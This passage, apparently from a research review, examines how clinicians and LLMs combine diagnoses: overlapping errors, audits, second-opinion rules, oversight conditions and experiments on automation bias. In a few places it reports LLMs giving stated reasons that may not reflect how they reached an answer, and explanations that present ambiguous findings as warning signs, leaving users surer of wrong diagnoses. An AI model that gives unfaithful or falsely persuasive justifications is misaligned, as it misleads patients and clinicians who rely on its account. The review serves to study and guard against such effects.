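Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and LLMs making different mistakes. When a physician and an LLM were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, but two LLMs did so much more often. Combining answers from physicians and LLMs therefore added support for the correct diagnosis while spreading the errors across different ones. A doctor who checks one LLM against another should expect less help than the results from these mixed groups suggest.

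The gain came from applying a formula to answers that nobody had discussed. A doctor given the merged list would have to decide whether to believe it, so *a* and *b* would still matter. The editors also chose the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. Developers have since replaced all five LLMs with more accurate ones, so the sizes of the four groups will have changed.

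Newer AI systems and physicians still miss some of the same diagnoses. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested five AI systems and a group of physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five systems matched the reference diagnosis in 70 cases, and all five missed it in eight. In seven of those eight, every physician response missed it too. Eight cases are very few, and the reference diagnosis may be wrong when everyone misses it. But if it was right in those seven cases, no combination of these systems' and physicians' answers would have included the correct diagnosis.

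### An audit of error overlap

A hospital cannot learn from a vendor's accuracy figures how much an LLM's errors overlap with those of its doctors. Two LLMs can both be 90% accurate while one fails on the cases the hospital's doctors get wrong and the other gets those cases right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt an LLM.

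In the audit, clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan without AI. The hospital runs a fixed version of the LLM on the same information, and evaluators score both answers against a standard chosen in advance. They sort the cases into the four groups and compare the rate of shared errors with the rate expected if clinicians and the LLM erred independently. The hospital then repeats the exercise with clinicians using the LLM to see which of its suggestions they accept, because the separate answers show only which errors it could correct. Any material change of version requires a new audit.

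Amoei and colleagues use 1,000 invented cases to illustrate how often a clinician and an LLM both err on the same case. Only the clinician errs in 8.0% of cases, only the LLM in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. In total, the clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and the LLM in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases, so the 1.5% rate is 2.1 times the independent rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse an LLM if the rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the independent rate, with a stricter limit for cases that could lead to serious harm.

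That threshold is very hard to meet. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error around 1.5% runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. If the margin includes the limit, the hospital has to collect more cases or restrict the LLM's use. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and an LLM with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts establish the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases, let alone do it again after each update.

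The threshold may also exclude useful tools. With *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.3, the LLM in the example would cut the clinician's error from 9.5% to 5.7%, compared with 5.4% under perfect independence. Raising *b* to 0.6 would increase the final error much more, to 7.5%, the same as the LLM alone. When errors are this rare, a hospital would learn more from how clinicians respond to wrong advice than from the ratio of shared errors. The exception is when errors cause serious harm, because a few shared errors may then matter more than the average.

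There are good reasons to expect clinicians and LLMs to make some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment from the 1980s in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which would be expected if some inputs are harder than others. In mammography, tumours that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. LLMs may also learn doctors' habits of thought from the medical texts they train on. Errors that are independent when measured separately may become correlated once each has the other's answer, so the order in which the clinician and the LLM answer matters. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published this four-group breakdown for its own cases, so the audit remains a proposal.

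### The rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a simpler safeguard that needs no audit. The physician makes a diagnosis first, and the AI then gives a second opinion. Nothing more needs to happen unless the AI contradicts the physician, in which case the case goes to another physician. Kempt and Nagel call this the "rule of disagreement".

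They begin with disagreement between two doctors. Each can ask for the other's reasons, and one may persuade the other or both may decide they need another test. An AI system, they argue, cannot take part in this exchange. It finds correlations in data, and methods that make its output easier to interpret still leave the physician to supply the reasons. It also does not revise its advice when the physician makes a good point. When the two disagree, the physician must either follow advice that nobody can justify or reject advice that is usually right without being able to explain the error. They compare this to receiving a contrary diagnosis from a colleague with an excellent record who dies before anyone can ask why. They say the treating doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, because nobody would be left to answer for it.

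Part of this argument is weaker for LLMs, because they give reasons and respond to objections. But an LLM's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and a fluent defence of a wrong diagnosis could be worse than no defence. There is still a case for asking another human, but it rests more on responsibility than on the AI's inability to explain itself.

In the first worked example, the rule leaves a sizeable number of errors unchecked. Suppose the decision has only two options, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. The physician and the AI disagree in 18% of cases, which go to a second physician. They agree in the other 82%, including the 6% of all cases in which both are wrong. About one in 14 agreed diagnoses is therefore mistaken, and none of these goes to a second physician. If a hospital used to get a second human opinion on every case, the rule would remove it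 from all the agreed cases, including the mistaken ones.

Open-ended diagnosis is different, because two judges can be wrong in different ways. If the physician suspects pneumonia, the AI suggests heart failure and the patient has a clot in the lung, the disagreement leads to a review by a second physician, who may find the right answer. The scattered errors in Zöller's data suggest that this would happen often. But the same variety means that many cases would need a second physician. In about half of all cases, physicians and LLMs ranked the correct diagnosis differently, or only one of them listed it. A hospital would have to decide how large a difference counts as a contradiction. A higher threshold would save time, but nobody else would check the cases that fall below it.

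The rule also depends on the second physician being right about the disputed cases. In the two-option example, a second physician who settles 80% of the disputes correctly lowers the final error to 9.6%. But the first physician is wrong in 14 of every 18 disputes, and colleagues with the same training may find the same cases hard. If the second physician repeats the first one's mistake in seven of those 14 and wrongly sides with the AI in one of the other four, the final error is 14%. That is better than the first physician's 20% alone, but worse than the 11.4% the same physician reached by weighing the AI's advice without a second physician. As Kempt and Nagel word it, the rule does not require the second physician to read the case before learning the two answers. Amoei and colleagues also send disagreements to another clinician, but they specify that this clinician be independent.

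Kempt and Nagel accept that the rule sacrifices some of the AI's speed and depends on doctors being available. They also recognize that physicians might ask the AI first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a blog post about the paper, they describe how a physician could then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits the AI's. They mention professional ethics as a remedy, along with software that responds only after the physician has committed to an answer.

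Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement is not enough, and that a physician needs to justify following an AI as much as departing from it. For Kempt and Nagel, a physician whose second opinion agrees has no reason to suspect a mistake. That is reasonable when deciding whether to blame the physician, but if both opinions are wrong, the patient still has the wrong diagnosis.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add that in some disagreements neither side is wrong. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor, who has heard the patient's fears about bleeding, prefers to watch and wait. Guidelines allow either choice. No audit could sort this case into one of the four groups, and sending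 it to a second physician would settle who decides but would not show that the overruled side was mistaken. The formula applies to diagnoses that time or a test can confirm, and much less well to treatment decisions.

### What the person overseeing the AI needs

Whether a clinician has a high *a* and a low *b* depends partly on the working conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively:

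- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose a course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

A junior doctor at four in the morning may meet only some of these conditions. The doctor has causal power, because they can overrule the software, and presumably wants the patient to get better, but exhaustion weakens self-control. Epistemic access is the hardest to supply, because a doctor who has never seen the disease may have no way to notice that the AI has missed it. More authority to overrule the software would not help with this. In the formula, epistemic access is the condition that separates *a* from *b*.

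Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, a junior doctor who could not have recognised the AI's error is not morally responsible for missing it, even if that doctor signed the record. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal test. But their argument conflicts with Kempt and Nagel's solution, which holds only physicians responsible and relies on them being able to bear that responsibility.

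Some of the factors Sterz and colleagues list apply to nearly every clinician who uses AI. Time pressure can undermine oversight, as can seeing the AI's answer before forming one's own. Making people explain their decisions may sharpen their attention, but if they have to file a report each time they override the system, they may stop overriding it. A person who has to oversee the AI while also using it to make decisions can face conflicting duties. The four conditions are a philosophical proposal, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting.

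Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on this work and divide oversight among several people. In their example of AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use the software mainly make the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits their decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for changes in the software's performance. This arrangement might catch errors that the clinician and the AI share. Neither can detect such an error at the time, but someone who follows up patients after an agreed diagnosis may learn that both were wrong.

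## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

Hospitals rarely find out how often clinicians abandon a correct diagnosis for the software's wrong one (the fraction *b* in the formula above). The software is usually right, the record rarely shows what the clinician thought before seeing its output, and the true diagnosis may take months to emerge. Seeded-error experiments avoid these problems because the researchers know the correct diagnoses and choose which cases carry wrong advice, without telling the clinicians which ones.

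Many researchers compare clinicians' accuracy on cases with wrong advice to their accuracy on other cases with right advice, but the two sets of cases may differ in difficulty. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving some clinicians right advice and others wrong advice on the same case. To measure *b* itself, they need each clinician's answer before and after the advice, because only a clinician who was right at first can lose a right answer.

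### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It suggested the wrong rating for 12 of the other 40.

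| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. When they were wrong, the more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which could lead to needless recalls in a screening programme.

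The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so we cannot tell from the results how many of the 12 they would have misjudged unaided. Confusing the two lowest categories would also matter less than some other errors, since both mean that the finding is benign. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs further study, not as proof of an effect.

Wrong advice may affect where radiologists look as well as what they conclude. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. In those cases, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and their eyes settled less often and for less time. If they missed cancers partly because they did not look at them, advising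 them to weigh the AI's output more carefully would not help much.

Wrong advice from a colleague may do as much harm as wrong advice from a machine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often review X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but some doctors saw them labelled as coming from an AI system and others as coming from an experienced radiologist.

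The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they relied on it just as much. A doctor saying they distrust AI is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its errors. The result also fits the English screening records, in which second readers agreed with a recall more often when they could see it. Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a tendency to follow the first answer seen, whether it comes from AI or a person.

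Among the radiologists, 27.5% misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, and 28.3% got both right. Among the other doctors, 41.7% got both wrong and 17.3% got both right. Gaube and colleagues call doctors who got both wrong "susceptible" and those who got both right "critical". But with only two such X-rays per doctor, luck could produce a similar pattern. By these figures, radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong. If every radiologist had an even chance on each X-ray, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. A hospital could not use such a short test to identify which of its doctors are easily misled.

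Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor anything else that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would be misled by the wrong advice. This seems to conflict with the mammography results, but with only two X-rays per doctor, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. Wrong advice was especially damaging when the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often miss things anyway.

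### Eardrum images

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors, most of them still training as family doctors. The participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and chose between a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum and acute infection, the diagnosis that may lead to antibiotics. They then judged the same photographs in a new order, with invented AI probabilities beside them. The highest probability was for the right diagnosis in 18 photographs and for a wrong one in three.

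| Clinical experience | Accuracy before and after right advice | Accuracy before and after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| 5 years or less | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, with gains in every group. Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong advice did not mislead the most experienced doctors, and their index of automation bias is lowest for that group. Yet these doctors' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on the three photographs with wrong advice, slightly more than any other group's. They remained the most accurate group because they had started with a large lead. In relative terms, their accuracy fell by about a third and the students' by about half. The evidence that experience made doctors better at resisting wrong advice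 is thin. The most experienced group had only 34 doctors, who gave about a hundred answers on these photographs.

Because everyone answered twice, both *a* and *b* can be estimated. When the AI gave wrong advice, participants who had been right at first switched to a wrong answer on 174 of 322 occasions, so *b* was 54%. When the AI gave right advice, participants who had been wrong at first corrected themselves on 784 of 1,530 occasions, so *a* was 51%. The published accuracy figures don't quite match these counts and would allow an *a* of up to about two-thirds. Either way, participants were not much more likely to accept good advice than bad. Their accuracy improved mainly because the AI was right on six out of seven photographs.

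Two factors probably inflate *b*. The three photographs with wrong advice were hard, and participants who had guessed the right answer had little reason to keep it. People also change their minds without prompting. When the AI agreed with a participant's right answer, the participant still switched to a wrong one 9% of the time. That is far below 54%, so this inconsistency explains only a small part of the effect.

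After participants saw the AI's probabilities, their agreement with one another beyond chance also rose, from 0.39 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. Much of the increase came from more people choosing the right answer. But on the three photographs with wrong advice, three-quarters of the final answers were wrong, so a colleague using the same software would often have confirmed the mistake.

### Written breast cases

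A very small experiment found the sharpest difference between junior and senior doctors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, recruited 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. All 20 read 15 fictional cases written by an LLM and checked by two radiologists. The cases described the scan findings in words, without images, and included an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each resident saw each case once, with either a reasonable estimate or one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

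The senior residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 90.7% of cases when given a reasonable estimate and 89.3% when given a wrong one. The junior residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. In the cancer cases, where a wrong estimate made the risk look too low, it fell from 92% (23 correct answers) to 48% (12 correct), each based on only 25 answers.

Even when the AI's estimates were reasonable, the junior residents put the cancer cases in the right BI-RADS group only 44% of the time. They usually knew what to do next but could not classify the lesion, perhaps because they were following the AI's high estimate. They resemble the novice in the worked example, whose results look good only while the AI is accurate.

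It is harder to explain why the senior residents resisted the wrong advice so well when very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did not. The written format may have helped. If a report describes a suspicious lesion and gives a low risk of cancer beside it, a trained reader can spot the contradiction without interpreting an image. The wrong estimates were also far off, and even the senior residents might have missed smaller errors.

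The results can't show whether the senior residents benefited from their extra years or from the breast rotation, because the junior group lacked both. The difference matters to a hospital because it can require a rotation before a resident uses the software, whereas experience takes years to gain. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so general instruction in AI may not substitute for either.

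### Pathologists under time pressure

Pathologists sometimes estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the share is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals do this for 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The researchers used a working AI model without inserting any errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

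With the AI, participants' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But a laboratory also needs to know whether the sample is above or below the minimum for its test, which the researchers set at 25%. Participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of the 560 estimates, giving up a right answer in 38 and correcting a mistake in 29. Some of these switches may have been ordinary variation, since the rounds were two weeks apart.

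Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that they cite from earlier studies in other medical fields. This rate is not directly comparable with the 54% from the eardrum experiment, because the 560 estimates include many on which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. Because *b* leaves those estimates out, it would be higher than 7%.

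Participants made 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown made these changes worse, raising their mean error from 19.4 to 27.8 points. Participants also moved their estimates further towards the AI's under time pressure. Both comparisons of harmful changes rest on very few cases, and a countdown only roughly imitates a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from a backlog.

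More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The statistical model predicts that people with over 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than those with under five, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). This measure combines good and bad advice, so it cannot show whether experience improved participants' judgement of the AI or only made them more stubborn. In the formula, *a* may have fallen along with *b*. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about novices.

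### Specialists and correct advice

Clinicians who ignored all AI advice would avoid its errors but lose the benefit of its correct advice, so it matters how experienced clinicians respond when the AI is right. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye to read 20 chest X-rays. Ten showed a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung, which can become life-threatening), and in five of these it was hard to see. The physicians first said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then looked at the X-ray again with the AI's markings and said whether they would order a CT scan, which shows the condition more reliably. Every AI output was correct, so the results provide evidence about *a* but not *b*.

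On the five subtle cases, the share of specialists who would order a scan rose by 42.6 percentage points, compared with 36.1 among general practitioners and 26.8 among emergency medicine residents. One would expect the opposite order if experience mainly made physicians harder to influence. Across all 20 X-rays, however, recent graduates changed their decisions more than physicians with longer experience did.

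The survey measured this poorly. It had no answer option for a physician to report that the AI had prompted the scan, and 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other. When Cırıl and colleagues removed the contradictory pairs, the overall rise in scan orders shrank from 18.6 points to 5.1. A physician who had already spotted the pneumothorax and then asked for a scan also counted as having changed course.

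A better measure is how often physicians went on to order a scan for subtle cases they had not identified at first. By the published counts, specialists did so in 78 of 99 such readings (79%) and general practitioners in 177 of 298 (59%). In both groups, about a third of these readings came from physicians who were unsure and already wanted a scan. Specialists may be better at seeing that a marked spot really is abnormal, in which case experience would raise *a*. Or they may be quicker to order a scan whenever the software marks something. The experiment had no false alarms, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

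### From the experiments to the clinic

In most of these experiments, wrong advice is much more common than a hospital would tolerate in routine use. The eardrum AI was wrong on one photograph in seven, the chest X-ray advice on one in four and the breast-risk estimates on half. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an experiment with 22 physicians, a real AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses omitted the correct one in eight of 16 cases. Researchers need frequent errors because doctors will read only a limited number of cases for a study. Gaube and colleagues stopped at eight X-rays so that enough doctors would finish. But frequent errors may make participants more wary of the advice. Clinicians who have watched a system get hundreds of cases right could be more trusting than these experiments suggest.

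Other features of the experiments could make clinicians look more gullible than they are. Wrong answers could not harm a patient. The doctors in the eardrum study had 30 seconds per photograph and could not test whether the eardrum moved, which is one of the best ways to detect fluid behind it. A doctor treating a real child could look again or ask a colleague.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis, using patient data and a mannequin they could examine. An experimenter playing the nurse then asked what to prescribe for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. This setup tests more of a physician's work than a web survey does, though the physician still knows that the patient is a mannequin.

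Seeded-error experiments measure how often clinicians accept an error they are shown. As in the formula, the harm also depends on how often only the AI is wrong. With the eardrum study's *b* of 54%, if only the AI were wrong in 4% of cases, it would add about two wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. At 1%, it would add about one per 200. A hospital could audit error overlap to find out how often only the AI is wrong, but it would also need its own estimate of *b*, because results vary too much with the task and the people for it to rely safely on any published figure.

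When researchers write the AI's advice, they decide when it is wrong, but in some clinical work the quality of the advice depends partly on the user. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, describe an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and used AI to help decide who needed a biopsy. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators because each operator chose the images it received. The operators' own recommendations did not improve after they saw the AI's answer, with 69.8% correct before and 69.2% after. Five patients are too few to generalise from, but Li and Wang take the result as a warning that AI will not necessarily help less experienced clinicians. A novice who captures a poor image may get worse advice than an expert would and be less able to recognise that the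 advice is poor.

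## Experiments on confidence and explanations among inexperienced users

A clinician who accepts a wrong AI suggestion may still feel uneasy about it and ask a colleague. That unease protects patients only if clinicians feel it more often when they are wrong than when they are right. Several experiments have therefore measured participants' confidence as well as their diagnoses. Some also varied the AI's explanations, since an explanation might help a user spot a bad suggestion.

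### Confidence and accuracy

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical placements. The researchers randomly assigned 37 students to each of three groups, which received no explanations, correct AI-generated explanations, or misleading ones that often argued from true premises to a wrong answer. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives these results:

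| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, on a 3-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Confidence rose by about the same amount whether the explanations were correct or misleading. Students with correct explanations were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, while those with misleading explanations were about equally sure of both.

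The 21% score without explanations is about what guessing would produce on questions with five options, so these students had very little knowledge to check an explanation against. By the published percentages, students who saw misleading explanations chose the promoted option on about 64% of all questions, compared with 20% in the group without explanations. It is unclear why students followed wrong explanations so readily but gained only two percentage points from correct ones. The misleading explanations may have pointed more openly to a particular option. Until someone repeats the trial, the harm from misleading explanations is better established than the lack of benefit from correct ones.

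*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with an LLM made more accurate diagnoses than both students without one and the LLM alone. To beat the LLM, the students must have corrected its wrong diagnoses more often than they rejected its correct ones, so inexperience does not always prevent people from catching an AI system's mistakes.

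Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, compared trainees with clinicians who had completed their medical training. Their software underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it found. Each of 21 participants read four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation.

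Participants were right in 57% of decisions with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it, but the evidence for this difference is also weak (p = .058). Nearly all of the increase came from the trainees, whose confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15 while their correct decisions fell from 13 of 20 to 11 of 20. The trained clinicians were already confident and changed little.

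| Correct decisions with the software | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 0 of 4 |
| Clinicians with completed training | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 4 of 6 (66.7%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

The effect of a wrong suggestion differed significantly between trainees and trained clinicians (p = .031), but the trainees' 0% comes from only four decisions. Leroy and colleagues suggest that the trained clinicians may have been too sceptical, because they did better when the software was wrong than when it was right. One more mistake by the trained clinicians on the wrong suggestions would have reversed that pattern.

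The study's most vivid example of possible automation bias came from a mistake, and the numbers are very small. The researchers accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Both trainees who read the case with the software got it wrong, while three of the four who read it without the software got it right.

AI advice can also make people more confident without changing their answers. When radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, they changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and their classification in only 9.7%. Most of the changes in confidence were increases. But no group reassessed the images without AI, so a second look may account for some of the increase.

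### Explanations for lay people and physicians

The largest experiments on explanations concern skin disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical backgrounds to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Each participant saw its prediction in one of four formats: with only a confidence level, with a heat map of the areas that influenced it, with similar photographs, or with a prose explanation from an LLM.

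Overall, the AI raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each format.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Lay people deferred most to the LLM explanations, which helped them more than any other format when the AI was right and hurt them more when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the extra harm compared with showing the prediction alone was statistically significant. The LLM explanations still improved overall accuracy the most because the AI was right on five out of six photographs. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the LLM explanations would produce more right answers than the prediction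 alone until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would therefore prefer the format that made the AI's errors most harmful.

Lay people's average confidence rose by only about 1.5%, but when the AI was wrong, LLM explanations made their confidence match their accuracy less closely. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the research, Zewe reports that lay people were surer of their wrong answers when an LLM helped them.

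The LLM rarely described features that were not in the photograph. More often, it interpreted ambiguous features as recognised warning signs. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a known sign of melanoma, so this looked like good evidence to someone who did not know that harmless moles can also be asymmetrical.

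These lay people lacked the training of junior clinicians, who have studied disease and seen some patients. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, on a harder task. The physicians saw photographs of many skin conditions and could name up to three diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong suggestions barely lowered their accuracy in any of the four formats.

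Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors, but the physicians' low starting accuracy may make them look more resistant than they were. They were initially right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct diagnoses to lose. If a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, accuracy would not change, even though the AI had misled the physician.

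Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer test of whether expertise helps. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers counted participants as "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than physicians, and it was also higher among people with less dermatology expertise.

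This measure partly reflects ability, since people who know little about skin disease may misdiagnose the cases the AI gets wrong even without following its advice. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before seeing the AI's advice (65.8% against 72.5%). The measure would make the people who need the most help look somewhat easier to mislead even if they weren't, though it is plausible that they are.

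For the physicians, LLM explanations seemed to improve calibration. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 without AI. The reported p-values imply that these correlations compare physicians with one another, with fewer than 30 in the LLM group. The results suggest that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate when they had LLM explanations, but they do not show that any individual physician could tell which of their own diagnoses were wrong.

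### Explanation formats for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of LLM output in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without an LLM. The others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

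The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Seeing the single diagnosis added 5.0 points and seeing the list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the LLM's errors.

The rest of their data gives that conclusion only limited support. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with little or no explanation. The reasoning therefore did not clearly make them better at rejecting wrong advice. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% correct) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%), which could explain part of the benefit. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical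 model that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. But when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect.

The list of five diagnoses had a clearer drawback. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of readings. In three of the seven such cases, GPT-4 had listed the correct diagnosis lower down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. The 63% to 80% figures are not the same as *b*, because the radiologists gave no answer before seeing GPT-4's, and some might have made the same mistake alone. GPT-4 also failed on different cases in different formats.

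The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so their impressions were a poor guide to which one improved their diagnoses. Because the radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, the experiment cannot show whether a first-year resident would benefit from the same step-by-step reasoning.

### Testing an explanation or relying on it

In Zewe's MIT News article, Xu said that clinicians and lay people use the same explanation differently. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

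Suppose an AI system diagnoses a rash as Lyme disease and gives its red ring as the explanation. A doctor who suspects ringworm knows that both conditions can cause a ring and knows which findings would tell them apart, so the doctor can look for scaling or ask about tick bites. A student who has no diagnosis in mind may look for a red ring because the explanation mentioned it, find one and take it as confirmation. The explanation and the rash then seem to the student to be two separate pieces of evidence, and the student hasn't been given the findings that would count against the diagnosis.

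This account fits the gap between medical students and physicians on the skin task. The physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. With LLM explanations, the share of fully deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, although the groups were small.

Many of the lay people judged each photograph on their own before they saw the AI's prediction, but wrong explanations still changed their minds. Someone who has guessed "harmless mole" has no reasons to support the guess and may not know what would count against the AI's suggestion. Sánchez hypothesises that checking a prose diagnosis takes the same reasoning as making one, which would explain why writing down a guess offers so little protection. None of these experiments recorded participants' reasons in enough detail to test this explanation directly.

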